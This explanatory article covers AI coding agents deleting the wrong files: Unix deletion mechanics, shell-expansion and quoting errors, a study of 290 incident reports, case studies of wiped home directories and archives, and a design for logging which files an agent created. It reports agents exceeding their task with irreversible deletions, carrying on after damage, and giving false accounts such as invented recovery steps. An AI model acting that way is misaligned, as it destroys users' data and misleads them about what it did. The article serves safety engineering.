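# Safe file deletion by AI agents

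## What happens when a file is deleted

Safe file deletion by AI agents is the problem of letting a language model remove files from a person's computer without destroying files outside its task. It became a practical problem once coding assistants could use a shell, the program that runs text commands. Much of their work involves deleting old build output, temporary scripts, and folders left behind by failed installations. The same command that deletes a temporary folder can also delete a folder of family photographs.

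An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. In a tool call, the model sends a short structured message naming a tool and its arguments, for instance the shell tool and the command `rm notes.txt`. The model cannot access the disk directly. A separate program, the harness, runs the call (sometimes after asking the user) and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next call. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are products of this kind. One run of an agent on a task, from launch to exit, is a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that span hundreds of such rounds. The commands run with the user's own privileges, so the agent can usually delete any file the user could, including every pre-session file, meaning a file that existed before the session began.

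### From a path to an inode

Linux and macOS share the Unix design, in which a file and its name are separate things. For each file, the file system keeps a numbered entry called an inode, which holds the file's size, owner, permissions, timestamps and the location of its data on the disk. Directories store the names instead, and each directory is little more than a list that pairs names with inode numbers. *Interlude*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021), gives the example of a file named `foo` with inode number 10, which appears in its directory as the pair ("foo", "10").

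A path is a route through these lists. Stanford's *CS111 Lecture Notes* trace the path `/a/b/c`. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts at the root directory, inode 1, which lists `a` with the number 17. Inode 17 is a directory that lists `b` with 23, and inode 23 is a directory that lists `c` with 42. Inode 42 is the file. Changing any of those three entries makes the same path lead somewhere else. A path without a leading slash starts from the process's working directory instead of the root, so `build/output` can name different folders depending on where the command runs.

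An inode can have several names, called hard links. According to *symlink(7)* in the Linux manual pages, a new hard link is indistinguishable from the first one. A symbolic link (symlink) is a separate small file that contains a path to another file or directory. If nothing exists at that path, the symlink is "dangling". When a symlink appears in the middle of a path, the kernel normally follows it and continues from there. *path_resolution(7)* in the same manual gives a limit of 40 symlinks per path.

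The timestamps include the birth time, which is when the file system created the inode. According to Debian's *inode(7)*, later writes change the modification time but not the birth time, and an inode number is unique only within one file system. A USB stick and the internal disk may therefore both have an inode 42.

### Deletion removes a name

The usual command for deleting a file is `rm`. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau ran it under a tool that prints every request a program makes to the kernel, and the only relevant line showed a call to `unlink`. This call takes a path, finds the last directory in it, and removes the file's entry from that directory's list.

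The file system frees a file's data only when its link count, a number in the inode that records how many names the file has, reaches zero. In the textbook's example, a file starts with one name and a link count of 1. Two more hard links raise the count to 3. Removing the first name lowers it to 2, and the contents remain readable under the other two names. Removing the second lowers it to 1. Removing the third lowers it to 0, and the file system then frees the inode and the blocks that held the data.

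A program that has opened a file holds a handle on it (in Unix terms, a file descriptor), which refers to the file without using its name. Both *unlink(2)* in the Linux manual pages and *unlink(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, the text of the common Unix standard, specify that if a file's last name is removed while a program still has the file open, the contents stay on disk until the last handle closes. This occasionally lets a user recover a deleted file. On Linux, the `/proc` directory gives access to files that a running program has open, including files with no name left, so a user who notices quickly can copy out a deleted log or database before the program is restarted.

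Calling `unlink` on a symlink removes the link and leaves its target alone, but this holds only when the symlink is the last component of the path. If `shared` is a symlink to a directory elsewhere, `rm shared` removes the link, while `rm shared/report.txt` follows the link and deletes `report.txt` from that other directory.

Windows differs on several of these points. By default, for example, it blocks the deletion of a file that a program has open.

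### Who may delete

Deleting a file edits the directory that contains its name, so a process needs write permission on that directory and search permission on the directories leading to it. It does not need write permission on the file, so making a file read-only protects its contents from editing but does not prevent its removal. When run from an interactive terminal, `rm` asks for confirmation before removing a write-protected file, but the kernel does not require this confirmation, and the `-f` option turns it off.

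Unix has a few stronger protections. If a directory has the "sticky bit" set, only a file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged processes can delete or rename that file. Shared temporary directories normally have it set. An administrator can also mark a file as immutable, which makes `unlink` fail, or mount a whole file system read-only.

The sticky bit does little to stop an agent from deleting the user's files, because the kernel treats an agent running under the user's account as their owner. Unix permissions separate one account from another. This was a sensible way to protect students' files from each other on a shared machine, but it doesn't distinguish between two actors using the same account. The immutable flag does stop an agent without administrator rights, but it also blocks the user's own edits, so few people would want to set it on files they are working on.

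### Losing the contents without deleting the file

Deletion is only one way to destroy a file's contents. A program can also overwrite the old bytes or truncate the file, which means cutting it to a shorter length. O'Reilly's *Truncating and Removing Files* describes how the file system can then free the storage beyond the new end. Truncation often happens as a side effect. A program that opens a file for writing with the `O_TRUNC` flag empties it before writing anything, and the shell does this when a command ends in `> results.txt`.

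Renaming can destroy data too. If a program renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt` and a `final.txt` already exists, the kernel replaces it in one indivisible step, without warning. Programs rely on this behaviour. For example, a text editor may save by writing the new version under a temporary name and renaming it over the old one, so that a crash doesn't leave the file half-written. Linux's `RENAME_NOREPLACE` flag makes the rename fail if the new name already exists, but the calling program has to request it and the file system has to support it, according to *rename(2)* in the Linux manual pages.

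The four operations differ in what they leave behind, as the following table shows for a file `f`.

| Operation | What the path leads to afterwards | What another hard link to the old file shows | Write permission needed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (`rm f`) | Nothing | The old contents | The directory |
| Overwriting (`cp new f`) | The same inode with new contents | The new contents | The file |
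| Truncation (`> f`) | The same inode, now empty | An empty file | The file |
| Renaming onto it (`mv new f`) | A different inode | The old contents | The directory |

A second hard link therefore protects a file's data against deletion but not against overwriting. Read-only permission on the file protects against overwriting but still allows deletion. No single precaution in the table covers all four rows.

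Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing the file system and examined the operation involved in the 207 that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Writes made up 44% of these cases and deletions 39%. In some of the write cases, agents had overwritten files with placeholder text or cut them to zero bytes. People post about what upset them, so these shares don't measure how often each kind of incident happens. Still, a safeguard that checks only for `rm` would miss a large part of the damage.

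### What the shell does before the command runs

When an agent sends `rm -rf $OUT/*` to the shell, the shell expands `$OUT/*` and passes the result to `rm`. The options `-r` and `-f` make `rm` descend into directories and delete without prompting. According to *Shell Expansions*, in the GNU manual for the widely used shell Bash, Bash replaces a leading `~` with the user's home directory and each variable with its value. It then splits the results into separate words at the spaces, replaces wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks. The first remaining word becomes the command and the others become its arguments, according to the manual's *Simple Command Expansion*.

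Suppose that `OUT` holds `/home/ana/tmp`. The shell expands the pattern `$OUT/*` into a list of the files in that folder, and `rm` deletes them as intended. If `OUT` is empty because an earlier step failed, the pattern becomes `/*`, and `rm` receives a list of the machine's top-level directories, including `/home`. A space in the path causes a different problem. If `OUT` holds `/home/ana/old work`, the shell splits the pattern into `/home/ana/old` and `work/*`, and the first may well be a directory that nobody asked to delete. Quoting the variable prevents the split but doesn't help when the variable is empty.

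Trying to delete a folder named `~` can delete the home directory instead. The shell doesn't expand a quoted tilde, so a script that runs `mkdir "~"` creates a folder named `~` in the working directory. If someone then tries to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell expands the unquoted tilde to the path of the home directory. The command `rm -rf ./~` would remove the folder, because the shell expands a tilde only at the start of a word. One report in Zhong and colleagues' collection describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory.

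The shell expands any variables, wildcards and tildes in a command before it starts `rm`. The program receives only the resulting list of paths, which doesn't show whether a person chose each path individually. Anyone who checks the command before it runs can't see this list, because the shell hasn't produced it yet.

### Why undelete tools often fail

Desktop file managers move deleted files to a trash folder, but `rm` calls `unlink` directly, so the files it deletes are not in the trash, where many people expect to find them.

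On a magnetic hard disk, freeing a block changes only the file system's records. The old bytes stay on the disk until a later write replaces them, and undelete tools search the free space for them. These tools have a fair chance of recovering the file if the user stops writing to the disk immediately.

Solid-state drives have mostly ended the recovery of deleted files with undelete tools. Flash memory can't be overwritten directly. The drive must first erase a sizeable region, and it works faster if it can do so in advance. The operating system therefore sends the drive a command called TRIM, which lists the blocks the file system has freed, and the drive may then discard their contents. On many drives, reading those blocks then returns only zeros, even if the flash cells still hold the old charge for a while, so an undelete tool that reads the drive in the ordinary way finds nothing.

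Some systems send TRIM soon after each deletion, some Linux distributions send it weekly, and some external enclosures don't pass it on. Recovery therefore sometimes succeeds, but users cannot rely on it. An agent that keeps working after a mistaken deletion also keeps writing to the space a recovery tool would need to search.

### What a safe deletion has to establish

`unlink` does not check where a file came from. The inode records the file's owner, but the user owns both a file the agent wrote a minute ago and a thesis from 2019. To delete a file safely, the agent must therefore first determine whether it created the file, using information from outside the inode.

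An agent that created a file identifies it by its path, but that path may lead to a different file by the time the agent deletes it. The user may have saved a file of their own under the same name, or a program may have replaced the original by renaming a new version to that path.

`unlink` has no inverse, so any mechanism for reversing a mistaken deletion has to be in place before the call runs. Zhong and colleagues found that the harm could not be fully undone in 40% of the reports where they could determine the outcome. In another 29%, recovery took the user substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. These figures cover every kind of misuse, not only deletion.

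## How agents come to delete the wrong files

The broadest evidence on this question comes from 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, that Zhong and colleagues collected. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports filed on the site where many software projects keep their code. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

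The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone had demonstrated an attack) and 83 as weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated harm). They labelled the causes and consequences of 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and adjusted their definitions as they went.

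The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits, where deletions made up 39% of operations. In 42% of these reports, the harm reached outside the project directory, the folder in which the user had launched the agent. It affected system files in 15% of reports, the user's own files in 14% and secrets such as passwords in 13%. There was no full recovery in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%, for instance of work not yet saved in Git, the version control system that most programmers use. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of reports and gave a false account, such as invented recovery steps, in 11%.

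Public reports can't show how often agents delete the wrong files, and this collection over-represents products whose users complain on GitHub. Claude Code has the most reports, with 97 compared with 61 for Codex and 37 for Cursor, but that order depends on how many people use each product and where they post. Losses that nobody noticed are very unlikely to be reported, so the 83% of users recorded as noticing the harm immediately is probably too high.

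### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and assigned the causes to three roles. Many reports have causes in more than one role, so the counts add up to well over 290.

| Role | Reports | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failures (147), rigid policy (130) |
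| User | 105 | Approval prompts turned off (80), prompts that told the user too little (31) |

Among the wrong actions, 76 reports describe a model pursuing the wrong goal, for example deleting files when the user had asked it to archive or rename them. In 50, the goal was roughly right but the scope was wrong. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project code. In another 27, the model used a tool incorrectly, for example by running a badly quoted command that wiped a drive.

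Instructions did not reliably prevent wrongful deletions. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in the conversation, because harnesses shorten the history when a session grows long. A model that follows instructions better would not fix the second problem, because it would no longer have the instruction.

The most common guardrail failure in the harness (77 reports) was that rules for the built-in file tools did not cover the shell, so an agent that could not use the delete tool could still run `rm`. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but not what the command would do. The harness total of 218 includes the 83 weaknesses, which were reported before any damage had happened. Such reports usually describe flaws in the product, so including them probably raises the harness's share compared with the model's.

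Users sometimes contribute to wrong deletions by turning off safeguards for practical reasons. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People who turn off approval prompts have often been answering hundreds of them in a session.

Individual cases are better than these counts for explaining how a particular command came to delete the wrong files, at least where the command is known.

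### Three ways to delete a home directory

The first case follows the tilde sequence described earlier. According to Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series that also promotes the company's sandbox for agents, a user reported the case in GitHub issue #12637 on 28 November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`, then tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`.

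The agent had made the folder, and deleting it was reasonable. Checking the command against a log of only the names of the agent's files would have allowed it, because the log would have included a folder called `~`. A useful check has to examine the path `rm` will receive after shell expansion.

Ten days later a Reddit user posted the second case. The post, which survives in a copy titled Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, describes a request to clean up packages in an old repository (a project folder under version control). The command was:

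`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three targets are ordinary project folders, but the fourth is the home directory. Nobody has established why the model added it. Here the dangerous argument was visible before the command ran, so even a simple text filter could have blocked the command.

The command quoted in Willison (2025) comes from Claude's own reading of the user's log after the event. Claude also wrote the post's list of what the command "would wipe out", which includes the Desktop, Documents and saved passwords. Docker later presented a similar list as what the user had lost. The user did report that the Mac was wiped and much work was gone, so the evidence of data loss doesn't depend on Claude's list.

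The third case involves the variable `HOME`, which holds the path of the home directory. Many programs look for their settings in that directory, so pointing `HOME` at a temporary folder is a sensible way to run a test without touching the real settings, as long as the later cleanup deletes the temporary folder.

On 10 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. The agent had started a second agent to review its work, and the second agent reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the deletion partway.

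Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran with full access and without its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can reach. The model would try to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory but delete the real home directory instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

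Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but this can easily happen because of how shells handle variables. In `HOME=/tmp/test ./run-tests`, the new value applies only to that command. If the next line is `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the shell uses the old value, even with the quotation marks. The same thing happens if the agent sets the variable in one tool call and cleans up in another that starts a new shell. Shumer's reported command contains the full path instead of a variable, so his case may have gone wrong at a slightly different point.

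A test of a deletion safeguard failed in a related way. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary folders that agents leave behind. The test gave the safeguard the path of his home directory, and the safeguard correctly classed it as dangerous. The test's cleanup step then used the same variable name, and the variable still held that path. Nothing made the cleanup step go through the safeguard, so it deleted the home directory.

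Guillemot recovered most of the data from version control, session logs and other traces. The variable collision is enough to explain the deletion, though Tom's Hardware speculates that an automatic switch to an older model during the session also contributed.

### Misplaced quotation marks

On 19 July 2026 an agent deleted part of the digital archive of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* draws its account from GitHub issue #82165 and from Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the society's project to record ancient inscriptions. He was using Claude Code to clear a web application's cache on WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

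The agent wrote a command that would find each cache directory and pass its path to a second, inner shell. The inner shell was to read the path from `$1`, the name for the first argument it received. The part that failed was this:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null"`

Because the instruction was in double quotation marks, the outer shell replaced `$1` before the inner shell started. The outer shell had no first argument, so `$1` became nothing. The inner shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which is equivalent to `rm -rf /*`, as in the earlier example of an empty variable. Single quotation marks would have left `$1` for the inner shell to fill in. The final `2>/dev/null` discarded error messages, including any "permission denied" lines that might have shown early on that `rm` was deleting files in the wrong place.

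The deletion ran for about four minutes and reached the Windows drives, which WSL2 mounts under `/mnt`. The agent noticed and tried to kill the process, but a safety classifier in the harness blocked it twice. Udaya then shut WSL2 down by hand. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including many photographs that were the only record of a site.

The quoting error is easy to confirm from the command. The CyberSec Guru's explanation of how the damage spread is less convincing. It relies on root privileges, but the full command ran `rm` as `www-data`, an ordinary account for the web server, and `rm` cannot raise its own privileges. By default, WSL2 shows Windows drives as writable to every Linux account, which would explain the losses on those drives but not the reported loss of databases that belonged to other Linux accounts.

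Windows has its own quoting rules, and agents get those wrong as well. A Cursor user's forum post, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, describes how an agent trying to remove one temporary folder deleted files across the whole `D:` drive. The Windows change log recorded about 210,000 file deletions in some 40 seconds. The poster blames a backslash just before the closing quotation mark, combined with the shell running inside the folder it had to delete. The agent saw that the folder still existed and concluded that the cleanup had failed, although the error output already listed folders at the top of the drive.

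In a similar post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, Cursor logged the user's consent to a call to its built-in `delete_file` tool, but logged no decision for the shell command that deleted files across the drive one step later.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A command can also name the right folder and still delete files elsewhere. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had removed 48,218 live files while deleting an old test copy. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked it to make eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the eleventh required a fresh test copy, so the agent first began deleting the old one.

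The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that makes one folder lead to another, and these led back to the live files. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python script to delete the copy and included a guard against following symbolic links. Windows treats junctions as a different kind of link, so the guard did not block them. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, deleting 55,550 files in total in 103 seconds.

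Git's local store was also deleted. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but the saved contents of those files were gone. A copy on another machine would have survived.

All of these details come from one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. The counts are consistent with each other, but they remain one developer's claim. The mechanism is credible because it has a precedent. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists an earlier GitHub issue, #36339, in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and removed the directory that holds every user's files.

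### Known losses with unclear causes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published a warning about losing files to Claude. He had asked it to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his Constitutional Law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files through Dropbox. In its apology, Claude attributed the loss to its own "carelessness", which doesn't identify the command or step that failed. A model's apology is weak evidence about causes anyway, because the model can write one without checking what happened.

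Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, Davidov wrote that the agent "tried renaming and accidentally deleted a folder". If he is right, the loss came from a rename that nobody expected to be dangerous, and the permission to delete had little to do with it. He found the photographs through an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days.

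The record of a deletion is sometimes incomplete. In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported in GitHub issue #10077 that Claude Code had deleted every file his account owned on a Linux system, with permission checks switched on. According to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, the log kept the command's output but not the command. Adversa AI, which sells a monitoring product for agents, still attributes the deletion to the way the shell expanded the command. That explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the log.

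### Sorting the failures

The cases suggest four kinds of failure. The agent may use a wrong path, so that a command meant for a suitable target reaches something else. It may be wrong about ownership, deleting the files it meant to delete but misjudging whose they are or what depends on them. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) describes an example outside the file system, in which the company PocketOS lost its production database in April 2026 after the agent guessed that a storage volume belonged only to a test system. The agent may also get the scope wrong and delete more than the user's request covers. Finally, a command may have a hidden side effect, destroying files that nothing in its text suggests it would destroy. Gemini CLI, for example, moved a series of files onto the same name, so each file replaced the one before.

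| Case | Intended target | Had the agent created the target? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder named `~` | The stray folder | Yes | Wrong path |
| Stray `~/` | Three project folders | Probably not | Wrong path, for unknown reasons |
| Redefined `HOME` | A temporary directory | Probably | Wrong path |
| Mythic Society | A web application's cache | No | Wrong path |
| "Only files it created" | The agent's own files | Yes | Wrong scope or wrong belief about ownership |
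| Duplicate files in Cursor | Duplicates | Not known | Wrong scope |
| 48,218 live files | An old test copy | Not known | Hidden side effect |
| Baude's lecture notes | None, as far as is known | Does not apply | Not established |

The fifth row is hard to classify. Zhong and colleagues counted the case as wrong scope, but an agent that has lost track of which files it made could delete the whole project while believing it was following the instruction. A reliable list of the agent's own files would help in that situation, but if the agent is ignoring the limit, something outside the model needs to block the deletion.

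Such a list would also catch many wrong paths if the harness compared it with the files a command would actually remove. The real home directory would not be on the list, whatever path the command used for it. For the junctions, the harness would have to check every file the script reached, because approving the top folder would have approved the rest.

The third column shows the limits of this approach. In the December 2025 case, the user wanted to remove three folders that were part of an old repository and had probably existed before the session. A rule that let the agent delete only its own files would have protected the home directory, but it would also have blocked the cleanup the user had asked for. The task is often to delete files that existed before the session, and permission to delete them has to come from the user.

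## Keeping a record of what the agent created

An agent may delete a file without the user's permission only if the provenance record shows that the agent created the file in the current session. The provenance record is a log of the files the agent has created, which the harness keeps where the agent cannot alter it. This rule covers most routine clean-up, and it limits the damage from a mistaken deletion, which usually destroys only work the agent has done since its launch.

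### Deletion as the inverse of creation

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They sort the agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, so it needs no undoing. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action can only be made good, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. An irreversible action has no remedy at an acceptable price. Formally, an action *a* is reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that

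exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the change that *a* makes to the world, ∘ means "after", and id is the change that leaves everything as it was. The paper's examples include creating a file, whose inverse is deleting it, and deleting unique data without a backup, which is irreversible.

The same `rm` command can be harmless or irreversible, depending on the file's history. Deleting a file that the agent created returns the directory to its earlier state. If the file existed before the agent started, creating a new one with the same name doesn't bring back its contents, because the new file is empty.

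In the equation, deletion directly follows creation, but in a real session other things happen in between. Suppose the agent creates `plan.md`, a user called Ana adds a page to it, and the agent then deletes it. The directory looks as it did at the start, but Ana's page is gone. Deletion exactly undoes creation only if nothing else has come to depend on the file. The filename must also have been unused at the start, or the agent overwrote an existing file instead of creating a new one.

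A record can show that the agent created a file and help detect later changes to its contents, but it can't show everything that depends on the file. Deleting files based on the record is therefore safest for scratch files that nobody else has used. Zhai and colleagues tested their ideas with simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel, so their results don't show how often deleting a file the agent created is harmless in practice.

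### Four ways to build the record

Leaving out a file the agent created is much less dangerous than recording one it didn't create. An omission makes the harness ask the user an unnecessary question, while a wrong entry may cause the harness to let the agent delete the file.

The easiest method is to log calls to the harness's own file tools. The harness runs these tools itself, so it has the path and can check whether the file already exists. Claude Code's checkpoints, which let a user return files to an earlier state, use a similar log. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, they track changes made through the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. Anthropic notes on another page that they do not track files modified by shell commands. This kind of log misses the files that compilers, package managers and scripts produce, which are most of the clutter that users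 ask agents to clear away.

Another method is to list the project directory before and after each command and attribute any new files to the command. This catches the output of every program, but it doesn't show which program made which file. If Ana saves a spreadsheet during a two-minute build, the spreadsheet is attributed to the build. A file that the agent moves in from elsewhere, as in `mv ~/Documents/thesis.docx .`, also looks new, although its birth time may be years in the past. The comparison misses anything outside the listed folders, and listing the whole disk before every command would be slow. Zhong and colleagues make the same objection to extending Git to every file an agent can reach.

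Operating systems can also report file operations as they happen, together with the process responsible. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux monitor that does this with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The monitor marks the agent's process, and every process it starts inherits the mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the monitor marks the file's inode, so the mark survives a rename. It updates the marks only after the kernel reports that the operation succeeded. The researchers ran a test scenario 30 times with each of two versions on two types of processor, and the monitor reconstructed the expected chain of events every time. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a separate stress test. The scenario was short and scripted, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work in a long, messy session.

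The monitor misses writes through io_uring, a Linux interface that queues operations for the kernel, and through memory-mapped files, which programs edit as if they were memory. Its marks also disappear at a restart, or when the kernel drops an inode from memory. The more serious problem for deletion is that the marks cover files the agent didn't create, so a harness could not safely treat them as permission to delete. Cui and colleagues designed the marks to trace the agent's influence, so a pre-session file receives one as soon as the agent writes to it. An unrelated program that reads a marked file also receives the mark and passes it on to whatever it writes next. If Ana's text editor opens the agent's notes and then saves her thesis, the thesis carries the agent's mark.

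Some event systems report attempts that may still fail. One is Endpoint Security, the macOS framework that sends file events to security software. In *Endpoint Security*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer had noticed deletion events for attempts that could fail afterwards. A reply confirmed that this is true of the framework's events in general, and that one call can produce several events if the system retries it. Another reply recommended the notification that follows each request, but the field it pointed to shows only whether the system allowed the operation, not whether it succeeded. If the agent tries to create `notes.txt` and fails because Ana already has a file of that name, a log of attempts would list her file as the agent's, and the agent could later delete it.

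A file system placed between the agent and the disk handles every operation, so it has both the request and the result. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps a journal that records each change alongside what the path pointed to before. The journal's "before" field is empty if the name was free and filled if the agent replaced something.

| Method | Files it misses | Files it may wrongly credit to the agent |
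|---|---|---|
| Logging the harness's file tools | Everything created through the shell | Few, if the tool confirms that the name was free |
| Comparing listings | Files outside the listed folders | Files that someone else saved during the command, or that the agent moved in |
| Operating-system events | Depends on the monitor; for Agent-Warden, io_uring and memory-mapped writes | Older files the agent wrote to; failed attempts, if the monitor logs them |
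| A file system that handles every operation | Changes by services running outside it | Few, if the journal includes what was there before |

A harness without its own file system can directly log the files its tools create, and add a file from a shell command to the record only if the file's name is new and an event shows that one of the agent's processes created it.

### What an entry contains

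In the blog post *Why Your Agent Can Use a Database but Can't Delete a File*, Mihaysi proposes logging an agent's actions like database transactions, so that cleaning up means undoing the session's operations. The sample log entry contains the action `write_file`, the path `src/utils/helpers.ts`, a time, and a rollback that deletes the file at that path. But `write_file` could mean creating a file or overwriting one. If `helpers.ts` existed before the session, the rollback would delete the user's file instead of restoring it. It would also delete any file the user had since put at the same path.

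An entry therefore needs the path and enough detail to identify the file itself. The following example describes a script that the agent wrote for Ana.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `/home/ana/site/check_links.py` | Locates the file, whatever the working directory |
| Device | 259:2 | Identifies the file system, because inode numbers repeat across file systems |
| Inode | 914207 | Identifies the file within that file system |
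| Birth time | 6 October 2026, 10:04:12.481 | Distinguishes the file from a later one that reuses the inode number |
| Content hash | `7c1e…` | Reveals whether the contents have changed |
| Session | `s-0412` | Separates this session's files from those of earlier ones |
| Command | Write tool, call 17 | Shows how the file came about |

A content hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents gives a different string. The harness compares these fields with the file on disk before a deletion, as the next section explains. The harness also has to update the recorded hash whenever the agent edits a file it created, or the agent's edits will look like someone else's.

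The harness should add a file to the record only after the file has been created. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the file is missing from the record and the user has to answer a question about it. If the harness wrote the entry first, a failed creation would leave a false entry. The agent could edit an ordinary log in the home directory, so the harness must store the record somewhere safer, such as under a separate account or outside the sandbox where the agent's commands run.

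A program can make sure that it is creating a new file by calling `open` with the flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`. The call fails if anything already has that name, even a dangling symlink. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one step, so no other program can create a file there in between.

Without exclusive creation, an overwritten file can later look like a new one. Its birth time reveals the overwrite if the program emptied the old file, but not if the program renamed a new file over it. In Bash, the `noclobber` option makes `>` fail instead of overwriting an existing file. Plain `mkdir` fails if the directory exists, but `mkdir -p` succeeds either way, so its success doesn't show that the agent created the directory. Compilers and package managers seldom create their output exclusively, so the harness needs a journal or a file listing made before the command ran to identify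 what they created.

### Files with a mixed history

A file that the agent overwrote still belongs to the user. Deleting it would not restore the old contents, which have to come from a backup or a copy made before the write.

Exclusive creation can still succeed at a path that held a file when the session started. For example, the agent could rename `config.json` to `config.old` and then create a new `config.json`. The new file is the agent's, but deleting it would leave the project without its configuration. The record therefore has to include the agent's renames and deletions, so that the harness can work out what was at each path when the session started.

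Renaming a file doesn't change who created it. If the agent renames its own file, the harness updates the path in the entry, and if it renames one of Ana's, the file remains a pre-session file. Moving one of Ana's files to another disk is riskier, because `mv` copies the data to a new inode and deletes the original. The new file has a new birth time, so it looks like the agent's work. The harness should still treat it as Ana's, because it holds the only copy of her data.

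Agents often copy a file before editing it. The copy is disposable while the original is unchanged, but after the edit it may be the only copy of the old version. The command field can help identify the original, since `cp config.json config.bak` names the source. By contrast, an agent can safely delete a hard link while another name for the file remains, but the record shouldn't list the link as a new file.

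Build output counts as the agent's if the agent's build created it in this session, even though the agent didn't choose the file names. If the output folder already existed, a build can replace some files, add others and leave the rest unchanged. The agent may then delete the new files one by one, but it needs permission to clear the whole folder. Ana could give that permission once for the project by saying that everything in `dist` is disposable.

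Files unpacked from an archive can have misleading dates. Tools such as `tar` restore the modification times stored in the archive, so a file that the agent unpacked a minute ago may appear to be from 2019, although its birth time is recent. The greater danger is that GNU `tar` by default replaces existing files that have the same names as files in the archive. Unpacking into a folder that the agent has just created with plain `mkdir` prevents this and simplifies clean-up.

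If Ana edits a file that the agent created, it contains her work and the agent has to ask before deleting it. The hash shows that the contents changed but not who changed them. An automatic formatter would also change the hash, so the harness will sometimes ask about a file nobody cares about. Ana may also come to depend on a file without editing it, for example by linking to it from a web page. If she commits the file to Git, the harness can detect that and should treat the file as hers from then on.

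An agent may hand part of its task to sub-agents. Their files belong to the same session, and each entry should also name the sub-agent that created the file. Sub-agents working in parallel should not delete each other's files, because one may still be using what another wrote. The main agent can clean up after they have all finished. Only the user, not the main agent, can give a sub-agent permission to delete files that existed before the session. A sub-agent can't easily tell whether permission came from the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent, so every task looks authorised.

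A resumed session counts as a new session because the earlier run ended. The restored conversation may still show that the agent created `report.md`, but Ana has had time to use the file, so it now counts as a pre-session file. A harness could reasonably list the unchanged files from the earlier run and ask her about them all at once. Claude Code users can also fork a session, which keeps the original and continues in a separate branch. If both branches inherited the record, each could delete files that the other was using.

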